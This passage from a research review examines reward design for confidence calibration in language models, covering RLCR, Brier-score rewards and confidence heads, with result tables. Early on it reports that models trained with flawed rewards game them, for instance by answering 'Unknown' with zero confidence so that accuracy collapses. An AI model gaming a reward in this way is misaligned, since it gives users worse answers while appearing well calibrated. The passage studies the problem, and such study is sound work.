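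Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA after randomly removing two source passages from each question, which made some questions much harder. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
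| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Models trained with flawed rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A low calibration error therefore shows success only if accuracy does not fall.

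Tan and colleagues also show that RLCR is an average of Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule over every confidence target t, with weight 2(1 − t). A model trained this way has to perform well at all targets, while the abstention scheme tests only one. Among the rewards that don't encourage deliberate errors, rewarding correctness alone left models the most overconfident.

Newer work changes the reward or the confidence used to compute it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that under RLCR, a right answer with zero confidence gets no more reward than a wrong one with zero confidence, and proposes a version that always rewards right answers more. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

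#### Stated confidence and token probabilities

None of these results shows that C fell, because C comes from token probabilities and RLCR trains a confidence number that the model writes. Reasoning before the answer makes token probabilities less informative. Once a model has written "so the capital must be Koror" in its reasoning, the word Koror in the answer is almost certain, even if the reasoning was weak. In the model rewarded only for correctness, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.50 on TriviaQA, which is chance level. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated probabilities to the model committing to an answer during its reasoning. C would probably be very high if measured at a reasoning model's final answer.

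A similar reward can train the output probabilities directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme for choosing among fixed options. The model samples option i with probability p_i and receives the reward a_i − p_i, where a_i is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average update is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(a_i - p_i)\,\nabla \ln p_i \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_i (a_i - p_i)^2$$

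which is half a step towards a lower Brier score. For an option that is 60% likely to be right, training stops at a probability of 0.6 instead of pushing it towards one, as a reward for accuracy alone would. This would act on C itself, but an open-ended question has far too many possible answers to list as options.

### Adding a confidence output

In the made-up-code experiment, Liang and colleagues tried to give Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a separate confidence output. They attached a small network, or head, to the last hidden state and trained it to predict whether the answer would be correct. In one version they trained the head afterwards, with the rest of the model fixed. In another they trained it together with the adapter that stores the codes.

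| Method | AUROC | Right answers kept when catching every invented code |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.967 | 0.5% |
| Head trained afterwards | 0.953 | 18.0% |
| Head trained jointly | 0.913 | 0.5% |
| Margin | 0.994 | 100% |

Joint training made the head worse. It also disturbed the hidden states of the stored facts, and margin's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.728. While the head was being trained on the hidden states, its gradients kept changing them. Liang and colleagues had used a low learning rate and continued the ordinary language training to prevent this, but neither was enough.

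They then tried to teach a head to predict margin, the distance to the nearest stored fact, in three stages:

1. For three epochs (passes through the training data), the adapter learned the codes and the head received no training.
2. For four epochs, the head learned to predict margin and the extra distance to the second-nearest fact, while the adapter continued to learn the codes.
3. For three epochs, the adapter stayed fixed and the head learned to turn these predictions into a probability of being correct.

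The predicted margin kept 58.5% of right answers while catching every invented code. Once trained, the head needs no stored list of facts to compare against, so it would be much easier to use in a large model than margin itself.

The published comparison lists margin at 100% on the same test, but that figure can't come from the last layer of the adapter trained with this head. Margin's AUROC there was 0.725 in the layer-by-layer test, and a score needs an AUROC of 1 to keep every right answer while catching every invented one. So the head may have done better than margin would have in the same model.

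The head's final probability of being correct was much less useful. It averaged 0.983 on invented codes, which were all wrong, and 1.000 on learned codes, which were all right. The AUROC was still 0.932 because it measures ranking, where even tiny differences count. But a user who saw these probabilities would have trusted almost every invented code, and rejecting all the invented codes would have left only 2% of the right answers. The head also gave a probability of 1.000 when the prompt contained a conflicting code, although only 56% of those answers were correct.

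Liang and colleagues suggest that the signal arrives too late to help within a single pass. In this adapter, margin became reliable only around layer 24 of 36, after the layers that mostly determine where the model looks for an answer. They propose running the model twice so that the second pass can use the signal from the first. RLCR already works somewhat like this, because the model writes its answer before it assesses its confidence, and each new token requires another pass.
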